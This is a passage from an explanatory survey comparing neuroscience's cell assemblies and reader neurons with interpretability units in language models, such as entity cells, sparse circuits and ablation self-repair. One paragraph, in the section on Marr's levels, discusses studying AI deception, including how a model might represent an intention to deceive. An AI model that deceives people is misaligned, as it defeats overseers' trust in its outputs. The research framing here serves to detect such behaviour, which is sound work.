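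Neurons had nevertheless averaged 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well they distinguished text containing the phrase. A neuron can thus separate test examples very well and still respond most strongly to something else. It is less clear whether the model itself uses a separate unit for each phrase, because a transcoder can learn a feature for anything that helps it reconstruct the output.

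### Training networks with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to have simple wiring. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This sparsity also makes the axes of the residual stream meaningful, since rotating them would replace most of the zeros with nonzero weights.

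Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average value. These circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (*dense*) models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance.

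One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
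3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. The same two brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so it wrongly predicts one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error, even in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is a harder test of the circuit than reproducing known answers.

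The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce leading models. They chose the circuits they studied by hand because the circuits seemed simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

The researchers studied an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps, called *bridges*, between the two models' activations. Changing a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carrying the change across a bridge made the dense model much more likely to output the other type of mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. These results are early evidence that the two models compute in related ways, but a circuit in the sparse model is still only a hypothesis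 about the dense one.

With so few nonzero weights, a single weight can be a candidate unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of these weights have an understandable role on their own, which is not true of dense models.

### Decomposing the weights of an existing network

*Parameter decomposition* looks for similarly simple parts in a network that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues cite two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which write a network's weights as a sum of simple components and try to make each input depend on only a few of them. For example, one small weight matrix has at least these two decompositions:

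```
| 2  1 |   | 1.5  1.5 |   |  0.5  −0.5 |
| 1  2 | = | 1.5  1.5 | + | −0.5   0.5 |

| 2  1 |   | 2  1 |   | 0  0 |
| 1  2 | = | 0  0 | + | 1  2 |
```

Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). In the first decomposition, only one component is active on each input, because the other multiplies it to zero. In the second, which separates the two output neurons, both components are active on every input. A preference for few active components therefore favors the first. If the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1) instead, both components would be active in either decomposition and this preference would not favor either one, so the units still depend on the data as well as the weights.

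The weight components add up to the original weights, so the full decomposition has no error term like a transcoder's. Error can return when researchers keep only the components that seem to matter for a prompt, since the discarded ones may still have small effects. Researchers also can't read these units directly from the activations, so they have to work out which components each input uses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* treats finding an interpretable set of weight components for dense models as an unsolved problem.

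## Effects downstream: what readers and behaviour respond to

Correlations and wiring diagrams suggest which neurons could act together, but not whether anything responds when they do. In *Neural syntax*, Buzsáki (2010) defined a cell assembly by that response, as a set of neurons whose spikes reach a downstream reader close enough together in time to make it fire.

### Defining an assembly by its readers

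Neuroscientists usually start from a stimulus. They show an animal a cup, note which neurons respond, and call those neurons the assembly for cups. Buzsáki objects that the observing brain creates the attributes by which we recognise an object, so they are not properties of the outside world. The experimenter's categories may therefore differ from the animal's. A definition based on readers doesn't require a stimulus, so researchers can apply it to a sleeping animal.

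It also differs from Hebb's definition, because the members need not be connected to one another. What matters is that their spikes arrive within the period over which the reader adds up its inputs. For the main excitatory cells of the awake cortex, this period is about 10 to 30 milliseconds. In a simple model, each spike adds 1 to the reader's input and then fades:

```
input at time t = Σ_k e^( −(t − t_k)/τ )
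```

Here `t_k` is the time of spike k and `τ` is how long the input takes to fall to 37% of its initial size. Suppose `τ` is 20 milliseconds and the reader fires when its input exceeds 2.5. Three spikes at 0, 2.5 and 5 milliseconds bring the input to 2.66, so the reader fires. Three spikes at 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds bring it only to 1.50, so the reader doesn't fire. The three neurons form an assembly only in the first case.

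Which neurons form an assembly also depends on the reader. One reader may have strong synapses from neurons 1, 5 and 9, and another from neurons 2, 6 and 10, so the two readers divide the same activity into different assemblies. A slower reader can combine several brief assemblies into a longer sequence, which Buzsáki compares to a word. Nobody can therefore list a population's assemblies from its activity alone.

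The same idea applies exactly in a transformer. A simple MLP neuron in a later layer responds only to a weighted sum of its inputs, so changes in its nullspace don't affect it, just as changes in a muscle's nullspace don't affect the muscle. The unit for that neuron is a direction, whether or not it corresponds to anything simple in the earlier layer. But a layer has thousands of readers with different weights, so this definition doesn't by itself produce a short list of units.

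### Readers in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala

Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, looked for readers in four rats. They recorded from two regions that send signals to each other, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, which is important for fear. They searched for assemblies during sleep, when there is little sensory input or movement, and used principal and independent component analysis to find groups of neurons that fired together within 15 milliseconds. They called these groups candidates until they could show that something responded to them.

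The candidate assemblies were stable. When the researchers split each recording into two sets of random intervals and analysed each set separately, 99% of the assemblies in one half had a significantly similar counterpart in the other. When they shuffled the spikes among neurons, preserving rises and falls in overall activity, they found almost no assemblies.

Next, they looked for "reader" neurons in the amygdala that tended to fire 10 to 30 milliseconds after a prefrontal assembly became active, and for prefrontal readers of amygdala assemblies. This delay is about how long signals take to travel between the two regions. They found 347 pairs of a prefrontal assembly and an amygdala reader, and 502 of an amygdala assembly and a prefrontal reader. Many readers also belonged to assemblies in their own region (82 of 204 in the amygdala and 278 of 404 in the prefrontal cortex), so one assembly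 may read another.

### Joint firing or more spikes?

A neuron that fires after an assembly may be responding only to one influential member, or to the total number of spikes. Pompili and colleagues tested both explanations in several ways.

When the researchers looked only at occasions when the assembly's one or two most influential members were silent, the readers still responded well above their baseline rate. The researchers then estimated each member's separate effect from spikes that occurred outside assembly activations, and added these effects to predict the response to the whole assembly. The actual response was larger than predicted, most clearly about 20 milliseconds after the assembly became active.

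The most direct test held the number of spikes constant by comparing moments when two assembly members, A and B, each fired once with moments when A fired twice and B was silent. Readers responded more to A and B together, but only when the two spikes were less than about 25 milliseconds apart. Comparing actual with predicted responses gave a similar limit of 20 to 25 milliseconds. These figures fit the period over which a cortical neuron adds up its inputs. The much slower assemblies that Russo and Durstewitz found in the cingulate cortex would need a different kind of reader.

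These controls cannot account for neurons that the electrodes missed. Suppose an assembly has 40 members, the researchers record four of them, and each member's spike adds 0.01 spikes to the reader's expected response. The four recorded members should then add 0.04, but when all 40 members fire, they add 0.40. The reader appears to respond ten times as strongly as the sum of its recorded inputs, although it only adds its inputs together. The same problem affects the test with A and B, because joint firing by two members is a better sign that the unrecorded members are active than two spikes from one member are. Two spikes from one member can also have less effect because synapses can respond less to a second spike that follows soon after the first. The results are therefore good evidence that readers respond to events in which these neurons fire together, but weaker evidence that readers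 detect the particular combination of recorded cells.

Readers also responded when some members of their assembly were missing, and their response followed an S-shaped curve better than a straight line. On such a curve, three of four members might produce 92% of the full response, where a straight line would give 75%, and one member might produce only 8% instead of 25%. Hebb expected an assembly to work even if some of its cells stayed silent. A reader with an S-shaped response would make that possible without the active cells having to recruit the silent ones. Readers could also distinguish their own assembly from others that shared at least a quarter of its members.

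### Changes after learning

If assemblies and readers carry signals between the two regions, learning should change the relationship between them. Pompili and colleagues compared sleep before and after the rats learned to associate a sound with a shock, and before and after *extinction*, in which the rats returned to the same chamber without the sounds or the shocks. Earlier work suggested that fear signals travel from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex, and that the prefrontal cortex alters amygdala signals during extinction.

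The results matched both expectations. After fear conditioning, more prefrontal readers changed their response to amygdala assemblies than after control sessions (p = 0.0017). After extinction, more amygdala readers changed their response to prefrontal assemblies (p = 0.035). Neither kind of learning significantly increased changes in the other direction. The evidence for the extinction effect is fairly weak, and the non-significant results don't establish that nothing changed.

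The study's main limitation is that the researchers never switched an assembly on or off. They explain that genetic methods can silence types of cell but not an arbitrary list of neurons. Optical methods can target individual cells, but the accompanying imaging is too slow to detect such brief assemblies, and silencing an assembly would require predicting when it was about to become active. The researchers instead used learning as an indirect intervention, but learning changes much else in the brain. Some of the pairs could still be explained by a third region that drives both the assembly and its supposed reader but takes longer to reach the reader.

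### Switching on small groups of cells

Other researchers have intervened directly with *optogenetics*, which makes neurons respond to light by giving them a light-sensitive protein. A hologram can split a laser beam to hit several chosen cells at once while sparing their neighbours. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (*Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, 2019) used this method in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to lick when they saw a moving grating (the "go" stimulus) and to refrain when they saw one at right angles to it.

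The go stimulus reliably activated a group of about 14 recorded neurons. The researchers used a statistical model of which cells fired together to identify members that seemed able to activate the rest. They then lowered the grating's contrast to make it harder to see, and stimulated two of these cells while it was on the screen. On trials with a correct lick, the number of active group members rose from 4.2 to 9.7. Stimulating other members of the same group raised it only to 4.7. Stimulating two well-chosen cells could therefore activate much of the group, as Hebb's theory predicts.

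The mice also did better, with their score (the percentage of go trials with a lick minus the percentage of no-go trials with a lick) rising from 58% to 83%. Only about 13 points of the increase came from more correct licks. Another 10 came from fewer mistaken licks at the no-go stimulus, and recall of a group does not explain that part because stimulation did not make the no-go group any more reliable.

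The researchers conclude that such groups can be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. To test necessity, they stimulated 6 to 13 unrelated cells during the go stimulus. This reduced the share of presentations on which the go group was reliably active from 88% to about 4%. The mice's score fell only from 82% to 67%, so they must still have licked on at least two-thirds of go trials. The group evidently helps, but the mice could usually do the task without activating it in its normal form. The extra activity may also have harmed performance directly.

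To test sufficiency, the researchers stimulated two cells while the mice looked at a grey screen. This reactivated the full group on only about 5% of attempts. On those trials the score was 71%, compared with 18% when only part of the group became active. But the researchers did not choose which trials would reactivate the full group. If a mouse was more alert on some trials, that could have made both full reactivation and licking more likely.

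Marshel and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, chose which cells to stimulate in mice by the grating orientation each cell responded to most strongly. Stimulating enough cells with the same preferred orientation recruited many others with related responses, and the mice made the choice appropriate to that orientation. The mice distinguished the artificial stimuli about as accurately as real gratings, according to the Simons Foundation's *Sculpting Light* (2020). Training on the task strengthened the recruitment but was not required for it, which suggests that the cells were already linked. Fewer cells were needed for the same effect in layer 5, one of the cortex's deeper layers, than in the more superficial layer 2/3.

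*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* adds a case in which the recruited pattern corresponds to something absent from the image. It reports that stimulating neurons that respond to illusory contours, the undrawn edges that people see between shapes, drives pattern completion within the primary visual cortex.

These experiments are much better evidence of causation than correlations are, but they don't confirm that the brain reads assemblies on the timescale that Pompili and colleagues found. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues identified their groups of neurons from calcium images taken about 200 milliseconds apart, so a group active within one image could contain several of Buzsáki's assemblies, or a sequence of cells that never fire together.

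### How few cells an animal can detect

If a mouse responds when researchers stimulate a group of cells, something in its brain must be able to read that group, but the group need not have been a unit before the experiment. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, trained mice to lick whenever light activated cells in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They began by illuminating the whole area and gradually moved to small groups of cells. They chose cells because they carried a light-sensitive protein, not because they fired together or had similar responses.

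The mice began to detect the stimulation when about 14 cells were active. At that point, their rate of licking had risen 10% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. It had risen 50% of the way with about 22 cells and 90% with about 37. Each stimulated cell fired around ten times, so the smallest detectable signal was about 140 spikes. The surrounding network partly counteracted the stimulation, and the more cells the researchers activated, the more neighbouring cells were suppressed.

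Earlier estimates of how many cells are enough to produce a response range from one to about 60. In some experiments, strongly stimulating a single neuron could produce a response, but many neurons had no effect, and the strongest effects came mainly from cells that were probably inhibitory. Dalgleish and colleagues point out that these experiments mostly stimulated layer 5, while theirs stimulated layer 2/3.

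With practice, the mice became better at detecting the stimulation of small groups of neurons. The improvement was about the same whether the researchers stimulated the same cells each day (12 percentage points) or different ones (9 points). The mice had apparently learned to notice unusual activity in that part of the cortex rather than to recognise a particular group. Because an animal can learn to use an arbitrary set of neurons, a successful stimulation experiment is weak evidence for a natural unit if the animal has trained on the stimulation itself. The experiment by Carrillo-Reid and colleagues is stronger in this respect because their mice had learned to respond to gratings rather than to stimulation.

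An animal that can detect activity in a brain area does not necessarily need that area. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* reports that destroying a small part of the barrel cortex lastingly impaired mice's ability to judge where an object was, but did not affect their performance on a task that required only detecting it. The effect of stimulating cells also varies with the animal's state and with what it is seeing, according to *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*.

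### Entity cells in language models

In language models, researchers can run similar experiments on one neuron at a time. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for *entity cells*, MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other named thing. They used 200 well-known entities and seven models, and got the clearest results with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

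They gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a z-score, `z`, relative to 399 unrelated prompts, and ranked the neurons by

```
score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)
```

The highest-ranked neuron became the candidate for that entity. For 99% of entities, this neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can score highly because its two responses happen to be nearly equal. A neuron with z-scores of 5.00 and 5.01 scores about 5,000, while one with much stronger responses of 20 and 22 scores 441. The causal tests therefore matter more than the ranking.

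In the first test, they multiplied the candidate's activation by a number between 1 and −3. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level, by a measure based on log-probabilities, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. Of the 200 candidates, 131 had a substantial effect specific to their own entity.

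Reversing a neuron's sign is a stronger intervention than switching it off. Suppose later layers receive ten units of activity along a direction that encodes Obama as the subject, and the neuron supplies three of them. Setting the neuron to zero leaves seven units, which may be enough for recall. Multiplying its activity by −3 changes its contribution from 3 to −9, for a total of −2. Recall would then fail even though the other sources of the signal were intact. The test shows that the neuron can block access to the facts, but not that the model would lose them without it. This may partly explain why one neuron was enough here, whereas Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many.

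In the second test, Yona and colleagues tried to supply a missing entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At that position, they set the neurons in the cell's layer to their average activity across entities, then changed only the entity's cell. They used the 109 questions for which the model had ranked a correct first token among its top five when given the real name. With the right cell, the model did so again for 63.3% of the questions. With a different entity's cell, or with the average activity alone, it did so for 1.8%.

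The researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, some up to 200 times as far from the average as the neuron's usual activity. This makes 63.3% an optimistic figure, but selection alone probably can't explain it. If each strength independently had a 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed only about 15% of the time. A more serious concern is that very high activity can have effects the neuron never has in normal use.

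An instruction-tuned version of the same model gave nearly the same results, with the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. This is not surprising, since the two share most of their training. In a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the causal evidence was weaker, and it was weaker still in most other families:

| Model | Cells with entity-specific effects, out of 200 | Of these, entities restored by injection |
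|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

For these counts, the researchers could change up to five neurons per entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, this restored only one more entity than changing a single neuron did.

### A grandmother cell or an access point?

The neuron that ranked highest for an entity often stayed the same when Yona and colleagues misspelled Obama's name, expanded the acronym FBI, or wrote "Paris" in another script. This resembles the concept cells that fire for both a person's picture and their written name. But a grandmother cell would also have to respond to nothing else. The ranking score compares a neuron's response to an entity with its response to general prompts, and isn't lowered if the neuron also responds to other entities.

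In the published list of cells, Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the last token, so these neurons may respond partly to that word rather than to a particular entity. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, and the results for misspellings and other scripts also count against it.

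The Obama cell probably doesn't contain the facts about Obama. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so activating the cell adds the same vector whether the question is about his spouse or his birthplace. Other parts of the model have to combine that vector with the question to retrieve the right fact. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as access points to distributed circuits. On this view, the cell plays much the same role as the two neurons that reactivated a larger group in the mouse's visual cortex.

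The representation of an entity can therefore be distributed even if one neuron is enough to activate it. An investigator might do well to start with that neuron to change which person the model represents, but has to study the later layers to learn how the model produces the name of Obama's wife.

### Why interventions mislead

Silencing a brain region can also disrupt regions that depend on it for their normal level of activity. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that temporarily silencing the motor cortex in rats severely disrupted a learned movement, yet rats with permanent damage to the area recovered the same skill without retraining. Songbirds showed the same pattern with a region called Nif. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC, a downstream region that controls song, but after permanent damage to Nif, HVC's activity and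 the song both recovered within days. The temporary experiment alone would have suggested that Nif was essential to producing the song.

Ablation can cause a similar error in an artificial network. For example, a neuron whose activation is always close to 5 carries almost no information about the input, but later layers can still depend on its constant contribution. Setting it to zero could badly damage the output, while setting it to its average would change almost nothing. Using the average is therefore usually safer, although it can still create combinations of activity that the model never produces by itself.

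An ablation can also make an important unit look unimportant, because later parts of the network compensate. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated all these heads at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this copying took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe similar compensation between whole attention layers. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

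Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, trace part of the compensation to the final normalisation layer, which rescales the residual stream and needs no backup mechanism. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the first coordinate favours the correct answer, and one head supplied 1 of the 3. The vector has length 5, so the answer's normalised score is 3/5 = 0.60. Without the head, the vector is (2, 4), its length is 4.47, and the score is 0.45. Dividing by the original length of 5 would have given 0.40. Rescaling therefore recovers about a quarter of the loss, even though no other head has changed what it does.

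The immediate effects of silencing therefore tend to mislead in opposite directions in brains and language models. In the songbirds, the immediate effect exaggerated the region's role, and recovery took days. In GPT-2, the network compensates within the same pass, so the immediate effect can understate what a head normally does.

### Necessary, sufficient and normally used

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour while the rest of the system works as usual. Neither property shows whether the unit is normally used, meaning that its activity helps to produce the behaviour in ordinary conditions. GPT-2 normally uses its name-copying heads, but can still produce the behaviour without them. Activating an arbitrary group of cells in the barrel cortex can be sufficient to make a trained mouse lick, although the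 group may have had no role in the mouse's behaviour before training. Shilov and colleagues test neuron communities for both necessity and sufficiency, which rules out some mistakes, but switching off nearly every neuron in a layer is far from ordinary conditions.

To test whether a model normally uses a unit, researchers can change the unit's activity while keeping it within its natural range. For the Obama cell, they could run a question about Obama but give the cell the activation it has when the same question is about Trump. They could first hold every later component except the final output at its original activity, which would measure the cell's direct effect before anything compensates for the change. They could then let the later components respond, which would show how much the model depends on the cell overall. They need both measurements because the first would miss any effect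 that passes through other neurons, and that may be most of the effect for a cell in an early layer.

For a cell assembly, the corresponding experiment would make the same neurons fire the same number of spikes, either within 20 milliseconds or spread over 100, while recording a suspected reader. If Buzsáki's definition applies, the reader should respond much more to the 20-millisecond pattern. Researchers could probably do this with existing equipment, since Marshel and colleagues already controlled individual cells with millisecond precision. Sufficiency will probably be easier to test than necessity, because blocking an assembly at the moment it forms naturally is much harder than stimulating its neurons.

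## Whether neuroscience's methods and lessons apply to artificial networks

Interpretability researchers use many of the same methods as neuroscientists, from recording single units to fitting Ising models. It is hard to tell how well these methods work on a brain, because nobody knows how the brain actually works and so can't check the results. One way to test the methods is to try them on a machine that engineers already understand.

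### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. A simulation based on this wiring diagram gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment, with no noise. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

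To imitate a lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one. Those 186 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, but a similar result in a brain might make them look like cells specialised for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding "grossly misleading".

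Testing so few games makes the mistake likely. Suppose one game in four needs a certain transistor while starting up. If we test three games, the chance that exactly one needs it is 3 × 0.25 × 0.75², or 42%. If we test 20 games, the chance falls to about 2%. Similarly, testing too few images can make a concept cell with a hundred triggers look as if it responds only to Jennifer Aniston.

Some other analyses were also misleading. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and found transistors whose spike rate depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results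 of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Other results were true but explained little. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, two matched the chip's clock and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Most pairs among 64 transistors were nearly uncorrelated, yet the group was far from independent. Schneidman and colleagues had found much the same pattern in the retina, but even a chip with very simple interactions can produce it. Average activity in parts of the chip also had rhythms like those of brain regions, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.

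### Is a processor a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is very different from a processor. It is analog and massively parallel, each neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and it evolved instead of being designed. But they point out that several differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor, and has parts with clearer boundaries. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

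The lesson about lesions applies less strongly to trained networks than to the chip. The chip reads its instructions from a game cartridge, so the same transistors can run any program and none is specific to Donkey Kong. A trained network stores what it learns in its own connections, and training can produce a neuron that specialises, such as the one that picked out JavaScript functions almost perfectly. If a lesion affects only one behaviour, that is therefore better evidence of specialisation in a network than in a chip, provided that researchers test enough other behaviours.

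The chip was also doing many things at once. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that anyone who knew it contained adders could have searched for one. Researchers can do both with language models. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama one kind of problem at a time, looked for the part that adds, and found 28 neurons. So the microprocessor experiment is a strong warning against applying standard analyses to uncontrolled activity, but a weaker objection to neuroscience's methods in general. It also shows that complete, noiseless data are not enough to explain a system, which matters for artificial networks because researchers have such data for them too.

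### The case for borrowing

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend borrowing a framework from David Marr, who had criticised Barlow for leaving out what problem the cells solve. Marr separated three levels of explanation. He and colleagues illustrate them with a model that completes sentences grammatically:

- *Computational.* What problem does the system solve? It produces grammatical sentences.
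- *Algorithmic.* What representations and steps does it use? It finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and chooses a matching verb.
- *Implementation.* Which parts carry out the steps? A certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

The list of 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for this task is an answer at the third level, but it does not describe the steps.

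Findings at one level can also correct a guess at another. For example, Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit showed why a model that seemed to count open brackets made mistakes on long lists. Behavioural tests alone could have revealed the mistakes but not their cause, and a researcher with only a list of the circuit's nodes would not have known to test long lists.

He and colleagues also apply the framework to deception. At the computational level, researchers would have to define lying for an AI system and work out when a model does it. They could then study how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and whether those representations are in a few places or spread throughout the network. He and colleagues think interpretability research has mostly addressed implementation and neglected the computational level. A search for "deception neurons" could easily go wrong if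 researchers had not decided, for example, whether a bluff in a game counts as deception.

Researchers can't use Marr's levels to choose a unit. Hu and colleagues address the choice more directly by treating it as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population also carries the information, and those who find a population pattern should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

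Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that an observer can decode from information that the system uses. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, `a` and `b`, and the later layers use only `a`. A classifier can decode `b` perfectly, but changing `b` has no effect on the output. Similarly, according to Hu and colleagues, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it.

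A unit's role may remain unclear even if the unit has an effect. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in an area at the front of each hemisphere predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown. The same design would suit GPT-2, where researchers could ablate the name-copying heads and the heads that take over for them, first separately and then together.

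### Did interpretability rediscover neuroscience?

Another argument for borrowing from neuroscience is that interpretability researchers keep arriving at ideas that neuroscientists already had. Neuroscientists studied mixed selectivity before polysemantic neurons became a central problem in language models. They used sparse coding to model the visual cortex in the 1990s, and they compared the geometry of population activity well before interpretability researchers turned to manifolds. If this pattern continues, reading more neuroscience could save interpretability researchers some time.

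Sceptics reply that the resemblance makes neuroscience's contribution look larger than it is. Distributed representation dates from a period when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped heavily, so the idea doesn't clearly belong to any one of them. Disabling a part to see what changes is common to most experimental sciences, and principal component analysis comes from statistics. It is also unclear how much the neuroscience theory of the past few decades has influenced interpretability.

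Neuroscience fairly clearly influenced the sparse autoencoder, which Barez and colleagues trace partly to a model of visual cortex. Mixed selectivity applies less well to artificial networks, because the nonlinear mixing that Rigotti and colleagues found in monkeys serves a different purpose from superposition and calls for different methods.

Even if neuroscience contributed little in the past, its ideas could be useful now. They are most useful when they make testable predictions about a network. For example, Whittington and Dorrell's constraints predict which data will produce specialised neurons.

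### What better access changes

Many of neuroscience's methods exist to cope with poor access to the brain, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they will transfer to artificial networks. Researchers have much better access to these networks, which removes some problems but not others.

| What researchers can do with a network | Problem this removes | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Record every neuron | Unrecorded members of a group | Many decompositions fit the same activity |
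| Replay any input exactly | Noise and changes in an animal's state | The chosen inputs may be too few or too similar |
| Read every weight | Missing synapses | Most connections may not matter for a given behaviour |
| Set any activation exactly | Silencing or stimulating the wrong cells | Other parts may compensate, and the activity may be unnatural |
| Train again from a new seed | Having only one history of learning to study | Units may recur because of the method |

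Recording every neuron would have removed the doubt about unrecorded assembly members in Pompili and colleagues' experiment. But a complete recording does not identify the right axes, and two SAEs can still decompose the same activations into different features.

Reading every weight has similar limits. He and colleagues note that researchers have mapped the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but that the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour.

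The biggest advantage of artificial networks is that researchers can intervene on them exactly, but nobody can try every intervention. At 1,000 tests a second, ablating every pair of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons would take more than three years for a single prompt, and ablating every group of three would take about half a million years. Testing neurons one at a time is feasible but would miss redundant groups like the "an" neurons, so researchers still need a theory or a search method to decide which groups to test.

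### What artificial networks lack

Artificial networks also lack some biological features that neuroscientists rely on, such as spike timing. An MLP neuron in a transformer has a single activation for each token, so researchers don't have to choose a bin width or decide how far to jitter spikes. They still have to choose which tokens to examine, and a search that covers only the last token, like Shilov and colleagues', can miss groups that work across several tokens.

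Artificial neurons also lack a physical location. The order of MLP neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers don't need the controls for distance that Ding and colleagues used in the mouse cortex. But there is also no pressure to keep connections short by placing related neurons together, so position within a layer doesn't help researchers identify which neurons belong to a group.

MLP neurons also have no cell types, so researchers cannot check clusters of them against independently identified types, as Bertram and colleagues could in the mouse retina. The lack of wiring costs and cell types removes complications, but it also removes useful evidence and some of the constraints that, in Whittington and Dorrell's theory, favour particular neurons over mixtures of them.

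Researchers can add constraints to an artificial network and retrain it, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse weights, to test whether a constraint produces clearer units. This is much harder to do in a brain.

### What laboratories now treat as units

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that researchers abandoned neurons too soon. Cammarata had helped find one of the original examples of superposition, a circuit in an image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay rejects that interpretation because no later neuron reads the combination. Buzsáki applies much the same standard to assemblies.

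Cammarata blames much of the confusion on the old classifier's architecture and on weak tools. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the classifier's last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on how many weak activations one counts, because a neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

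In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. inneratom-ai, whose counts cover 23 models, objects that the paper's sparsity figures come from only one. In that model, keeping the strongest 7.8% of the tested neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can also depend on whether researchers study its inputs or its effects. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but with either one the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

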